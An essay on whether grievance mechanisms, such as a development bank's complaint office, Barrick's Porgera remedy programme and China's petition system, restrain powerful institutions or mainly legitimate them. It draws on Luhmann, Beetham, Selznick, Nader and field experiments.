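# Do complaint channels restrain powerful institutions or only legitimate them?

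## Complaint channels and the argument that they legitimate power

A complaint channel is a standing procedure through which people affected by an institution can ask it, or a body it has accepted, to review what it did to them. Development banks, police forces, welfare offices, clothing brands and social media companies run such channels, under names such as ombudsman, inspection panel, appeals board, hotline and, most often in development work, grievance mechanism. Open Government Partnership's *Grievance Redress Mechanisms in the Public Sector* (2022), a review of global evidence, defines these mechanisms as institutionalized processes through which people can complain about services they were entitled to receive, and seek redress. The review concentrates on public services in the Global South, where the mechanisms are fairly new and spreading fast. Its definition covers a mother whose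 food ration never arrived but is too narrow to cover a farmer whose field an institution flooded, because the farmer never asked for a service.

Defenders regard complaint channels as a check on power that people can use even if they have no vote and cannot afford a lawyer. Critics answer that the channels mostly help the institutions that run them, because angry people fill in forms, staff sort their grievances into separate files, and the institution can say publicly that it listens. The two sides often mean different things when they say a channel "works". They may mean that a family received compensation, that an institution gave up something it wanted, or only that people calmed down.

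### One complaint, from letter to policy

Suppose an international development bank lends a government the money for a dam whose reservoir will flood a valley where 200 families farm. The bank's resettlement policy requires the government to compensate people who lose their land. The government pays the 120 families who hold title deeds but gives nothing to the other 80, who have farmed the riverbank for generations without deeds. These families have no vote in the bank, but it has a complaint office, and they write to it.

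The first stage is intake, when the office receives and registers the letter. Many complaints could fail to get this far, because the families have to know that the office exists, write in a language its staff can read, and sign their names in a country whose government wants the dam.

Next, staff decide whether the complaint is eligible. They check that the families live in the affected area, that the harm comes from something the bank financed, and that the families went to the project managers first. The letter claims that the dam should not exist and that the government left 80 families out of the compensation. The office may only hear complaints that the bank broke its own policies, and no bank policy forbids dams. So staff, acting in good faith, accept the claim about compensation and drop the claim about the dam, which was the larger part of the grievance.

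Investigators then read the loan file, visit the valley and interview people. They judge what they learn against the bank's written policy. A court might apply a statute or a constitution instead, and the same facts could then lead to a quite different finding.

The office finds that bank staff should have made sure the government counted everyone who farmed the land, and that they did not. It publishes the finding, though some offices would send it only to management. Other people decide the remedy separately. The office makes recommendations, the bank's managers negotiate, and the government eventually pays the 80 families for their lost crops. A year later the bank's board rewrites the resettlement policy so that future borrowers must survey farmers without title, but the dam still opens on schedule.

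### What a complaint can win

The families in the valley won several things, and these differ a good deal in what they cost the bank.

| Outcome | In the dam case | What the bank gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A reply | A letter explains the compensation rules | Staff time |
| An individual remedy | 80 families receive money for lost crops | Some goodwill with the borrower, perhaps some money |
| A published finding | A public report concludes that bank staff broke policy | Some reputation, and control of the story |
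| A new written policy | Future borrowers must survey farmers without title | Freedom on paper in later projects |
| A changed practice | Survey teams go out, and the bank withholds money until they have finished | Time and money on every later project |
| A changed core decision | The bank lowers the dam, moves it or cancels the loan | The thing it wanted |

A core decision is one that the institution values highly and would give up only under pressure, unlike the minor decisions it can easily concede. The table ranks outcomes by how much they burden the institution. Complainants may well rank them differently. For example, a family that has lost its harvest may prefer the money to the report. The ranking is also rough, since a damning finding that reaches the newspapers can burden a bank more than a policy that nobody enforces. The step from written policy to practice is the easiest to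 overlook, because a board can quickly adopt a policy and list it in the annual report years before anyone knows whether field staff follow it.

### Restraint and legitimation

A channel restrains an institution when it leads the institution to make a decision that goes against its own preference and that it would not have made without the channel. If the government had planned all along to pay the 80 families out of next year's budget, the payment is a welcome remedy, but the complaint restrained nobody. A channel can also restrain an institution without anyone filing a complaint. A project manager at the bank who fears a complaint may survey the riverbank before anyone writes a letter, and complaint statistics would not capture that effect.

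Legitimation is whatever makes an institution's power appear rightful to some audience, whether or not it is rightful. In *Legitimation and Delegitimation in Global Governance*, the political scientists Bexell, Jönsson and Uhlin (2022) similarly define legitimation, for bodies such as the World Health Organization, as processes that may reinforce people's beliefs that an institution's rule is rightful and appropriately exercised. Delegitimation covers processes that challenge those beliefs. The word "may" matters because an institution can try to legitimate itself and fail.

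*The Challenge of Stability* (Shulman, 2023) distinguishes the question of what makes an authority proper from the question of whether and why the people under it consider it proper. The first concerns normative legitimacy, which a power has if it is actually justified, whatever anyone believes. The second concerns sociological legitimacy, which a power has if people accept it as rightful. A well-run propaganda ministry can produce sociological legitimacy without normative legitimacy. Critics worry that a complaint channel might do the same.

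A complaint channel can also persuade some people that an institution is legitimate without persuading others. The audience for the bank's complaint office includes the families in the valley, the bank's own staff, the governments that fund the bank, and judges who might otherwise ask whether it deserves immunity from lawsuits. Every family in the valley could think the office a sham while a parliament on another continent votes the bank more money because the office exists.

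Restraint and legitimation can therefore occur in any combination. If the complaint forces the bank to lower the dam, and the bank then cites the case to its funders, the channel has both restrained and legitimated the bank. If the bank lowers the dam but campaigners use the finding to show that it breaks its own rules, the channel has restrained the bank and damaged its standing. A courteous reply that changes nothing can still reassure the funders. A channel that nobody knows about does neither. So evidence that a channel legitimates an institution is not evidence that it fails to restrain it, although writers on both sides sometimes argue as if one ruled out the other.

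### The argument in steps

The case against complaint channels has many versions. Put as premises and a conclusion, it runs like this:

1. Complaint channels absorb dissent. They draw off time, leaders or claims that would otherwise have gone into open opposition.
2. They individualize structural harms. Staff handle a harm that comes from a rule or policy as separate personal cases, so nobody examines the rule.
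3. They lend legitimacy to the institution in the eyes of some audience.
4. They leave core decisions as they were.
5. So they serve power more than they limit it.

People in the valley who might have blocked the access road spent two years collecting crop records (premise 1). The complaint about the dam became 80 compensation files (premise 2). The bank described the case in a brochure (premise 3), and the dam opened (premise 4).

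The premises are harder to reconcile than they seem. Absorption requires that people use the channel, and people will stop using a channel that never gives them anything. If premise 4 meant that complaints change nothing, premise 1 would be hard to believe. Critics can avoid this problem by emphasizing the word "core". On their best account, the institution makes real but minor concessions, which keep complainants hopeful while core decisions stay out of reach. This makes the argument harder to refute with success stories, because it predicts results like the 80 payments. Complaints that changed core decisions would count against it.

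Premise 3 also needs qualifying. If a channel restrains an institution, people have good reason to trust that institution more. Legitimation counts against the channel only when it leads people to trust the institution more than the restraint justifies.

Even if all four premises are true, they do not guarantee the conclusion, because "more than" requires a comparison. If the road blockade would have ended in arrests and no money, then the channel absorbed a protest that was worth little to the families and paid them something.

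### How much the conclusion claims

People who accept the argument do not all mean the same thing by it, and the versions need very different proof.

The mildest version of the argument is that channels fall short. Showing this requires a standard, such as the remedy the institution promised, and a record of results to compare with it. There is a good deal of such evidence. *The Politics of Complaint* (Hossain, Joshi and Pande, 2023) reviews the literature on formal grievance mechanisms in the Global South and finds that systems which look like grievance systems may do little to help people complain, and even less to get them redress. Without enough power to act on complaints, it says, such systems appear "more ornamental". But someone can accept this criticism and still want more complaint channels. Oxfam America's *From compliance to remedy*, on workers in global supply chains, starts from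 the same criticism and proposes redesigning the mechanisms so that they deliver remedy.

A stronger claim is that complaint channels leave people worse off than they would be with no channel at all. Proving this requires a comparison between people who had a channel and similar people who did not, or at least a credible account of what the complainants would otherwise have done and won. A list of failures is not enough, however long, because a complaint can fail without leaving anyone worse off. A family whose letter goes unanswered is harmed by the channel only if they lost something by writing, such as the chance to sue before a deadline or to protest while construction could still be stopped.

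The strongest claim is that complaint channels exist to legitimate power, but a channel's effects do not establish its purpose. A hospital's complaint desk may calm patients, but the hospital may have opened it because it lost a lawsuit or because a nurse thought patients deserved one. Proving the purpose would require other evidence, such as minutes in which the founders say what they want the channel for, design choices that make sense only if remedy was never the aim, or a habit of trimming the channel's powers whenever it starts to constrain the institution. Even a channel created to legitimate power might end up restraining it, as when a government sets up a tribunal purely for show and then finds that it has to obey its rulings.

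Perhaps nobody designs complaint channels to legitimate power, but the channels that legitimate it survive while those that restrain it lose their budgets. Critics tend to blur this possibility into the claim that legitimation is the channels' purpose. Hossain and colleagues report that grievance systems that worked unusually well have not always attracted the political support to expand. This could be because institutions weed out channels that restrain them, or because good systems are expensive and ministries are short of money, so the finding alone does not show that channels are selected for legitimating power.

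Whether a complaint channel seems to work depends on what one compares it with. The complaint in the valley looks like a success compared with having no channel, because 80 families have money they would not have had. It looks feeble compared with a court that could halt construction, although a court would also have turned the families into claimants with separate losses, and might have taken ten years. How it compares with open protest depends on how protests in that country usually end. The right comparison also depends on the decision being made. Someone thinking of abolishing the office should ask what the families would do without it, while someone designing a new bank can ask whether to set up a court instead, a choice the families never had.

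### What a procedure can justify

*Legitimation durch Verfahren* ("legitimation through procedure"), published by the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann in 1969, gives the most detailed account of how procedures absorb protest. Luhmann wanted to know how a modern state gets people who share so few values to accept decisions they dislike. Before his academic career, he had worked in a court and then as a ministry official who dealt with restitution claims. According to Shulman, he regarded the student uprisings of the time with ironic disdain and supported the proceedings that the students called manipulative.

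Luhmann's main case is the trial. People enter because the outcome is open and they might win. Once inside, they take on the role of claimant, which requires them to state their case precisely, stay consistent, and allow the other side to reply. Each statement rules out others they could have made earlier, a process Luhmann compared to a funnel. By the end, the claimant has a narrow, carefully worded personal interest, and it is too late to present it as everybody's cause. Machura (2017), in *Legitimation durch Verfahren*, an article named after Luhmann's book, gives the example of a tenant whose grievance might have set off a wide campaign for tenants' interests. Before a civil judge, it becomes an everyday quarrel with one landlord. If the tenant loses and keeps protesting, people start to avoid them as someone who talks only about the lawsuit.

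The loser never has to agree. Luhmann expected silent bitterness and thought it harmless as long as it stayed isolated. He wrote that the functions of a proceeding include making dissatisfaction specific and splintering and absorbing protest. These are premises 1 and 2 of the critique, but he offered them to explain how societies hold together.

The mechanism works only under certain conditions, however. Machura points out that Luhmann held that uncertainty about the result drives the whole process. Where the result is fixed in advance, the proceeding is a mere ritual. The decision-makers must also present themselves as independent, and Machura notes that independence may be missing when, for instance, an employee contests a disciplinary measure through the firm's internal complaint procedure. So on Luhmann's account, a channel in which the institution can never lose would be bad at absorbing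 protest.

He also assumed that people already trust the system as a whole. The loser ends up isolated only because the neighbors respect the court. This probably doesn't carry over to a valley whose people never had any reason to trust a foreign bank. There, a farmer who loses before the complaint office may come home to neighbors who sympathize and rally in support.

Luhmann went further and proposed to call a decision legitimate whenever one can expect people to acquiesce in it. Shulman rejects this, I think rightly, as a theory of stability under another name, and argues that Luhmann himself could not keep justification out.</thinking> 

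Luhmann defined legitimacy as a willingness to accept decisions "within certain tolerance limits", and people set such limits by their sense of what a government may rightly do. He also relied on their trust that the system will let them lead a dignified life, which is close to believing that the system is justified. Machura recounts later empirical research that links acceptance to whether a procedure looks fair. Some of this research found that people judge a procedure fairer when they can state their views, which is known as the voice effect.

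The British political theorist David Beetham offers a better way to separate what a complaint channel can justify from what it cannot. In *The Legitimation of Power*, Beetham (1991) objects to equating legitimacy with people's belief in it, a habit he traces to Max Weber. He argues that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is different from people believing that it is legitimate. His example is the British electoral system, whose results drifted away from the votes cast in a society that believes in representation. The system's legitimacy weakened before the public took much notice. By this reasoning, a survey that asks the families whether they trust the bank does not settle whether the bank's power over them is legitimate.

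Beetham distinguishes three levels of legitimacy. Power should conform to established rules. Those rules should be justifiable by beliefs that the powerful and their subordinates share, including beliefs about where authority comes from and whether it serves a general interest. Subordinates should also have shown consent through actions that count as consent in their society.

A complaint office is most effective at checking whether an institution followed its own rules. It can establish whether the bank followed its resettlement policy, and sometimes make it do so. It can do very little to determine whether the rules themselves are justified. Even if the office finds that the bank complied with every policy, it has not established who gave the bank authority over the valley, or whether the dam serves anyone besides the cities downstream.

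Consent is the level of legitimacy that is hard to apply to complaints. Beetham argues that acts of consent create a commitment whatever the motive behind them, and that the powerful can show them to third parties as confirmation of their legitimacy. His examples are contracts, oaths and votes, and do not include complaints. A family can ask a bank for compensation for a flooded field without agreeing that the bank had any right to flood it. Still, a distant parliament may take a register of 400 complaints as a sign that 400 people accept the bank as the proper authority to ask.

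### The legitimation trap

In *The legitimation trap*, the management scholars Mergen and Özbilgin (2026) give the most careful recent version of this critique. They write about postcolonial states and discuss courts, waiting lists, elections and audits more than complaint offices, but their account extends readily to those offices. They define a legitimation trap as an arrangement in which procedurally valid decisions certify an unjust order and narrow the terms in which people can challenge it. They criticize what they call procedural sufficiency, the idea that once officials have completed the authorized steps there is nothing left to judge. They still consider hearings, reasons and appeals indispensable, and they cite E. P. Thompson's history of the Black Act to argue that law constrained power even within a property order that class power had made.

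The trap works through two kinds of closure. Authoritative closure occurs when people treat a completed procedure as reason enough to accept the decision. For example, the bank tells a journalist that the complaint office has dealt with the valley, and the conversation ends. Categorical closure occurs when an institution classifies an injury as something smaller, such as an eligibility problem, a budget delay or an individual case. In the valley, this happened at the eligibility stage, when the objection to the dam was left out of the complaint.

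Mergen and Özbilgin name four conditions that make closure more likely:

- An authorized institution controls a remedy, resource or form of recognition that people cannot practically do without.
- The chain from decision to harm runs through several agencies or companies, so that responsibility fragments.
- Auditable measures are available to stand in for real effects.
- The routes for reopening a decision are weak, costly or endlessly deferred.

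The dam case meets all of them fairly easily. Only the bank and the government can pay the families. The bank, the ministry and the contractor can each blame the others. The office can report how many complaints it closed within 90 days, and nobody hears appeals.

The most useful part of the theory is that its conditions do not include belief. People who understand the trap can still be caught in it, because they need the documents, judgments and payments that the institution controls. A critic of complaint channels therefore does not have to show that they deceive anyone. This also bears on Beetham's level of consent, because people who use the only authorized route may do so out of dependence, without endorsing the institution at all. Some claimants may come to blame themselves for their exclusion, but Mergen and Özbilgin treat this as one possible response among several, and they cite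 a national survey in which South Africans attributed poverty more to structural causes than to individual ones.

One weakness of the theory is that recognizing a trap requires first judging the underlying order unjust, which the bank will dispute. Another is that Mergen and Özbilgin describe their three cases, from Nigeria, South Africa and Bolivia, as illustrations and not as a test, so the cases don't show how common the trap is. They do apply their threshold strictly. In the Niger Delta, communities spent years arguing over jurisdiction before the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that their pollution claims against Shell's parent company could proceed. Mergen and Özbilgin count this as costly delay but not as proof of a trap, because it does not show that anyone offered the procedure as a complete answer to the question of justice.

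South Africa is their clearest example of categorical closure and also their best counterexample to authoritative closure. The constitution promises access to adequate housing, and the housing system turns that promise into a place in a queue. Irene Grootboom, who lived in an informal settlement without water or sewage services, took the government to the Constitutional Court with her neighbors after officials had evicted them and destroyed their shelters. In 2000 the court ruled that the national housing programme was inadequate because it made no provision for people in desperate need. The ruling changed the standard the state had to meet, which is one of the larger gains a complaint can win, but Grootboom still had no permanent housing when she died in 2008.

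Other people stayed in the queue without relying on it. Researchers in Cape Town found that some residents kept their registration current and hoped for a house, but meanwhile occupied land, got around the rules, bargained with officials and sometimes mobilized.

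## Whether complaining replaces open opposition

The Cape Town residents who occupied land while staying on the housing register were using the official channel and resisting at the same time. Critics who think channels absorb dissent expect people who use them more to resist less. We can't tell from the order of events alone whether these critics are right. Suppose the families in the valley write to the bank in March, and nobody blocks the access road in June. They may have been too busy collecting crop records for their complaint. But they may never have planned a blockade, the police may have scared them off, or the bank may have paid them enough that they no longer wanted one.

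Good evidence would come from a bank that opened complaint offices in some districts several years before others, for reasons unrelated to how restless the districts were. If protest then fell in the early districts, even among people whose complaints had failed, the channel would have replaced protest. A successful complaint is weaker evidence because it can end a protest by resolving the grievance. The reasons for choosing the districts matter because institutions tend to open channels where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the channels appear to cause unrest. Researchers would also need to follow the organizers, since a channel could draw away the people able to run a long campaign without changing the number of marches.

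The available evidence falls short of this standard, but it includes two randomized experiments and some detailed records of what people gave up when they complained.

### Delay and friction

A complaint that takes two years uses up time that people could have spent organizing. *Why use a grievance mechanism*, a guide by the Dutch research organization SOMO for communities in conflict with companies, warns that some mechanisms take far too long and impose many procedural hurdles. Delay most harms opposition that has a deadline. Families opposing a dam, for example, can block the road while construction trucks need it, but a blockade can't stop the dam once the reservoir has filled.

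The best measurement of how many complainants give up when they meet a small obstacle comes from Reddit, where much less is at stake. Reddit is a discussion site made up of communities run by volunteer moderators, who can ban users but must let them appeal. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month experiment in a picture-sharing community with more than 29 million members. The experiment randomly split 880 banned users who appealed into two groups. The 438 in the control group wrote to the moderators as usual. A bot sent the other 442 a web form asking what they had done, what they would do differently, and which of five sample comments the community should allow. Moderators saw these appeals only after the user had completed the form. Only 131 of the 442 completed it, although half of those who did took less than five minutes.

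Users with weak cases dropped out more often. Of those whose first message was abusive, 8.7 percent completed the form, compared with 32.7 percent of everyone else. Moderators granted 42 appeals in the group that got the form and 48 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the form cut the moderators' queue by 70 percent and seems to have kept few people from winning an appeal. But the numbers are small, and by a rough calculation the form could have lowered the success rate by as much as 40 percent. Atreja and colleagues also knew little about who dropped out, and they note that people whose first language is not English may have found the form harder.

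Friction pushes people out of the complaint channel but leaves them free to oppose the institution by other means. It absorbs opposition only if they leave too tired or discouraged to do anything else, and the experiment did not track what dropouts did next. A similar form in the valley would probably turn away people who read poorly or have little spare time, whether or not they had a strong claim. Because they are neighbors, they could still organize together.

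### Rules about silence and sequence

SOMO reports that some complaint channels have confidentiality rules that can limit what people discuss publicly during mediation. A campaign may then have to stay quiet for months, and supporters who hear nothing may lose interest. But SOMO also points out that filing a complaint can attract press coverage that persuades politicians and investors to act, so a campaign may gain publicity before mediation begins.

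Other rules control the order in which people can use their options. Some mechanisms refuse a complaint while a court case on the same matter is pending, so a community must choose one or wait. The law can also require people to complain first. In the United States, the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996 bars prisoners from suing in federal court over prison conditions until they have exhausted the prison's own grievance procedure. In *Woodford v. Ngo* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a prisoner who misses the prison's filing deadline has not met this requirement, so filing a grievance late can prevent a lawsuit. The grievance procedure clearly displaces another form of opposition here, because without the rule prisoners could go straight to court. But the rule applies only to lawsuits, and prisoners can still start a hunger strike without filing a grievance first.

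### Quiet settlements and seats at the table

In the 1970s, senior American judges began to promote mediation as a cheaper and friendlier alternative to court. The American anthropologist Laura Nader argued that a system designed to produce harmony treats the complainant's anger as the problem. Someone claims that a company did wrong, and the mediator asks what both sides need to move on. The two sides then reach a private agreement that names no wrongdoer and sets no precedent for later complainants to cite. Nader called this coercive harmony, because anyone who insists on establishing who was right starts to look unreasonable.

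Laura Nader's historical and ethnographic evidence shows how mediation can change a claim, but not how many people would otherwise have fought. Her own fieldwork also complicates the argument. In *Harmony Ideology* (1990), she described Zapotec villagers in southern Mexico who presented themselves as peaceable partly to keep state officials out of their affairs. This appearance of harmony protected the weaker side, probably because the villagers ran their own court.

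An institution can also bring its likely opponents inside. The classic account is the sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress created in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region. Selznick defined co-optation as bringing new people into an organization's leadership or policymaking to avert threats to its stability. Formal co-optation gives them titles, committee seats and administrative work while others keep making the decisions. Informal co-optation gives real power to a group strong enough to harm the organization.

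The TVA did both. It enrolled ordinary farmers in local associations that helped with its fertilizer programme, and it let the state agricultural colleges, which were allied with better-off farmers, run much of its work on farming. The colleges in turn defended the TVA against its political enemies. But under the colleges' influence, the TVA bought less land around its reservoirs for public use and sided with them against a federal agency that helped poor tenants.

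The colleges restrained the TVA because it needed them. People harmed by an institution seldom have such leverage, so the institution is more likely to offer their leaders a seat on an advisory panel, which requires it to give up little. An organizer who accepts may lose the time to campaign and the trust of other campaigners. Selznick's study is not evidence of how often this happens, because he followed one agency and did not compare it with a similar one that left its critics outside.

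### Signing away the right to sue at Porgera

Open opposition produced the complaint channel at the Porgera gold mine in Papua New Guinea. Security guards at the mine raped women from the surrounding villages over many years. According to EarthRights International, an American legal organization that later represented some of the women, a local group reported evidence of the assaults in 2006. In 2008 the chief executive of Barrick Gold, the mine's Canadian majority owner, dismissed the allegations as untrue. After years of pressure from local groups and foreign researchers, Barrick commissioned an internal investigation in 2010, and in 2012 it opened a remedy programme for women whom mine employees had sexually assaulted.

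*Righting Wrongs* (Knuckey and Giannini, 2015) reports on a three-year investigation by human rights clinics at Columbia and Harvard. About 120 women signed agreements with the programme. Barrick valued the typical package at about 23,630 kina, including a "business grant" of 15,000 kina, while EarthRights puts the total at 21,320 kina, or about $8,500. In return, each woman promised never to seek compensation or bring a civil case over the sexual violence, in Papua New Guinea or anywhere else. Barrick wrote the waiver and would not negotiate it, but after critics objected, it changed the wording to exclude criminal cases.

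The programme provided a legal adviser, but she worked in the same room as the staff who heard the claims, and several women thought she was the company's lawyer. Barrick told the clinics that no claimant had used the fund to hire her own lawyer. Some women thought the waiver barred any criticism of Barrick, so it silenced people more than its terms required.

The agreements also resemble the settlements that Nader criticized. They expressed regret for the harm but admitted no liability. EarthRights says that many women asked for compensation according to local custom, and that the programme's advisory panel refused and instead offered them business training and start-up grants.

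Eleven women rejected the packages and prepared to sue with EarthRights' help. They settled in April 2015, before anyone had filed a case. The terms are confidential, but Knuckey and Giannini report that the settlement was believed to be worth about ten times as much as the packages, and women in Porgera spoke of 200,000 kina each. The women who had signed waivers lived in the same community and soon heard about the settlement. They protested and demanded equal treatment, and Barrick paid each of them another 30,000 kina. Barrick said the money was meant to bring them broadly into line with the women who had settled outside the programme. The payment raised each woman's total to about 53,600 kina, roughly a quarter of the 200,000 kina reported for those who had settled.

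So the waiver did replace a lawsuit, and the eleven women's settlement suggests that the threat of one was worth far more than the packages. But the difference probably overstates what most of the other women lost, because they had no lawyer ready to sue abroad and many saw no realistic way to take a mining company to court at home. Barrick may also have been willing to pay the eleven so much because about 120 others could no longer sue. Knuckey and Giannini want Barrick to rescind the waiver, but they conclude that many of the women would probably have received no remedy without the programme.

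The waiver did not replace protest. Women who had signed away their legal claims went on to protest together and more than doubled what they had received. Barrick defended the waiver as a way to avoid paying twice for the same injury. Knuckey and Giannini propose the simpler solution of deducting the package from any later court award.

Enodo Rights, a consultancy that Barrick hired to assess the programme, viewed the payments more favorably. In its summary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pillar III on the Ground* (2016), Enodo calls them "equitable, even generous, under international law", but adds that the process left many women disaffected, stigmatized and abused. EarthRights International objects that comparing awards with average income in each country, as Enodo did, implies that poor women deserve less than rich women for the same crime.

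### China's letters and visits

China's petition system, known as xinfang ("letters and visits"), handles complaints on a far larger scale. Offices throughout the government, the courts, the police and the Communist Party take part in it. The legal scholar Carl Minzner told a 2009 roundtable that these offices have little power to resolve complaints themselves. His remarks are recorded in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *China's Citizen Complaint System* (2010). The offices usually refer a petition to another agency, and occasionally they investigate it or get a senior official to step in. In 2003, offices at county level and above received about 11.5 million petitions, roughly twice the number of cases the courts handled.

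Minzner cited research by the Chinese scholar Yu Jianrong, who found that officials address fewer than 0.2 percent of individual petitions. But *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (Chen, Pan and Xu 2016) reports that in a 2013 survey in 29 provincial capitals, 54.8 percent of respondents who had made a complaint or suggestion to local government said it had helped them resolve their problem. The survey covered residents of large cities and included minor requests, so Yu's figure is probably a better guide for someone with a serious grievance against an official. Sara Davis, who interviewed 34 petitioners for Human Rights Watch in 2005, told the roundtable that only one had received a letter from the Supreme Court in response to his petition. He had more than twenty such letters, and the head of the court's petition office had told him they were useless.

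Groups have better prospects, because officials' careers depend on keeping them quiet. In Anhui province, a local official received a warning if 20 or more petitioners went to Beijing together, and a suspension if 30 or more did. In 2006, 70 migrant workers there lost a court case over unpaid wages and surrounded the provincial Party headquarters. Party leaders met the next day and arranged compensation, even though this technically violated the court's decision. Minzner stressed that such victories are rare. Still, a mass petition is both a complaint and a protest, so complaining in China often doesn't replace open opposition.

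Chen and colleagues tested whether the threat of protest makes officials more responsive. They posted a request for help on the web forums of 2,103 county governments, in the name of an invented man who had lost his job. The man said his residential committee had turned him down for Dibao, a minimum income benefit. The researchers randomly varied one part of the message.

| What the message added | Counties | Share that replied |
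|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 519 | 32 percent |
| Others have the same problem, and we will see what we can do together | 525 | About 10 points higher |
| I will have to report this to higher officials | 531 | About 8 points higher |
| I am a loyal, long-standing Party member | 528 | About 4 points higher, possibly by chance |

The hint of collective action also raised the share of counties that replied publicly by more than 10 percentage points, from a base of 21 percent. But replying takes a county little effort, and the experiment did not measure whether a real applicant would have received any money.

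Both sides can use this result. Critics can argue that officials answer people who might protest in order to stop them from protesting, which is what absorption means. But if so, the channel depends on protest remaining a credible threat. If complaining ever replaced all open opposition, county officials would lose one of their main reasons to reply.

### Complaints as information for rulers

The threat to go to higher officials worked because those officials want to know what their subordinates are doing. Leaders in Beijing cannot easily see whether a county official has stolen farmland, and the official will not report it. They can learn of it from farmers' petitions, which also show where anger is building. According to research cited in Open Government Partnership's review, China's extensive complaint systems help sustain authoritarian rule by letting citizens monitor lower officials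 and by dealing with sources of discontent.

A channel like this can restrain a county official while strengthening the government above that official. It can also direct anger at local officials instead of the central government. A farmer who believes that honest leaders in Beijing would help if they knew about the theft is unlikely to blame them for the policy that made it possible.

This information becomes less reliable, however, when officials are punished for the complaints. *Petitioning Beijing* (Li, Liu and O'Brien, 2012) uses interviews and archival sources to study a wave of petitioning between 2003 and 2006. In late 2004 the central authorities began ranking provinces by the number of disruptive petitioners who came to the capital from each. Local officials responded by bringing petitioners home by force and bribing staff at the national petition bureau to delete registrations.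 The courts are involved too. *Stability justice* (2024), which draws on published judgments and interviews with judges and prosecutors, reports that petitioners accused of threatening social stability spend longer in detention before trial. Fewer recorded complaints may therefore mean only that officials have become better at suppressing them.

### When a refused complaint starts a protest

The wave of petitions began after new national leaders presented themselves as siding with ordinary people. Petitioners took this as encouragement, and police officials estimated that for much of the next three years about a quarter of a million of them were seeking hearings. At first the government was fairly accommodating, and even arranged free buses to the ministries. But petitioners waited days for a registration form, and then one ministry sent them on to the next. Some began to stage mock attempts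 to storm government gates, and tipped off foreign reporters beforehand. This suggests that a welcoming channel does not reliably absorb opposition.

Some petitioners went home and protested after their complaints failed. In September 2004, four men from Hanyuan county in Sichuan spent nearly two weeks in Beijing with a complaint about compensation for people displaced by a dam. They visited 23 ministries and received one formal response, from a ministry that said the matter was outside its jurisdiction. The men returned to Hanyuan and launched a protest that became violent and disrupted the province for weeks.

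O'Brien and Li's *Rightful Resistance in Rural China* (2006) describes opposition that grows out of official promises, in which villagers use the state's own laws and policies against the officials who ignore them. Villagers might learn, for instance, that a central regulation limits local fees, and petition higher officials to enforce it. If that fails, they may read the regulation out in public and confront the township government. By then they know who else has the same grievance and can show that they tried petitioning first. Officials also find it awkward to punish people for demanding what the government has already promised.

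Refusal can also lead petitioners to organize. The philosopher Li Xiaorong told the Congressional-Executive Commission on China that petitioners persecuted first at home and then in Beijing become organized, and that the frightened government punishes the organizers harshly. One petitioners' association, registered in Hong Kong in 2008, had about 80,000 members from the mainland. Few petitioners seem to have set out to be activists. Davis found that most of those she met were ordinary people and many believed firmly in the Communist Party's ideals.

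These cases show that complaining can feed opposition, but not how often it does, because petitioners who go home defeated usually leave no record, unlike those who protest violently. Li and colleagues note that many disappointed petitioners gave up, but they do not estimate how many. National trends do not settle the question either. In a talk summarized in the Carnegie Endowment's *Seeking Justice* (2006), Yu described social tensions as having reached record levels, some fifty years after the government set up the petition system. Tensions might have been even higher without the system.

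Petitioning declined in late 2006, but this is poor evidence that the complaint channel had absorbed the discontent. New rules in 2005 required petitioners to go through each level of government in turn and to send no more than five representatives. Local officials paid some petitioners to stop, and police recruited others as informants with free phones, monthly stipends and bonuses. Once petitioners learned there were spies among them, distrust made it very hard to organize large protests.

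## How a harm caused by a rule becomes a set of individual cases

China's limit of five representatives per petition still leaves some room for a group, but many complaint channels take up only one person's grievance at a time. This is sensible when a clerk has lost someone's file. When a rule causes the harm, handling complaints separately can lead to the individualization that critics describe, even if everyone involved acts in good faith.

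### One wrong rule and a thousand complaints

Suppose a million people who qualify for a heating allowance apply for it. To prevent fraud, the ministry that pays it programs its computers to reject any application if the name does not match the tax register. The rule wrongly denies the allowance to 20,000 people, most of them women who changed their surnames when they married.

One of these women complains. The form has boxes for her name, her case number and the mistake she thinks the staff made. Her real objection is that the rule shuts out married women, but no box fits that, so she attaches a letter. The handler has to file the complaint under one of the ministry's headings and picks "missing document", which is a small example of what Mergen and Özbilgin call categorical closure. The handler then looks for a cause in her file and finds no marriage certificate. She sends one, and the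 ministry pays her everything it owes her. The handler was competent and she received a full remedy, but the handler had no authority over the rule and no reason to question it, since the computer had applied it correctly.

Suppose that 5 percent of the 20,000, or 1,000 people, complain and that 60 percent of them succeed. The ministry pays 600 people and leaves 19,400 without the allowance, so the rate of wrongful denial falls from 2 percent to 1.94 percent. The ministry can truthfully report that most complaints succeed, because the success rate counts only people who complained. The share of the harm that complaints correct equals the complaint rate multiplied by the success rate, here 0.05 × 0.60, or 3 percent. Even if every complainant won, the rate of wrongful denial would fall only to 1.9 percent.

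A reviewer could instead draw 500 rejected applications at random, whether or not the applicants complained. If the ministry also correctly rejected 30,000 people who did not qualify, about 200 of the 500 rejections would be wrong, and most of those would involve a changed surname. Suppose the reviewer reports this, the ministry changes the rule so that staff request a marriage certificate before they reject anyone, and the change helps nine in ten of the people wrongly denied.

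| | Complaints alone | Sample and rule change |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 1,000 | 500 |
| People who get the allowance after all | 600 | 18,000 |
| People still wrongly denied | 19,400 | 2,000 |
| Wrongful denial rate | 1.94 percent | 0.2 percent |

The rule change costs the ministry far more than the table shows. Staff have to check thousands of certificates, and the ministry pays the allowance to 30 times as many people, so it might prefer to handle the complaints instead. The example also assumes that one rule caused nearly all the errors. If 20,000 separate typing mistakes had caused them, there would be no rule to change, and the ministry would have to correct each case individually.

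### How company complaint handlers restate a claim

In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating on grounds including race and sex, and many large employers have staff who hear discrimination complaints. *Employers' Handling of Discrimination Complaints* (Edelman, Erlanger and Lande, 1991) reports interviews of about two hours each with such staff at ten large employers in a midwestern state, including a bank, a college and two hospitals.

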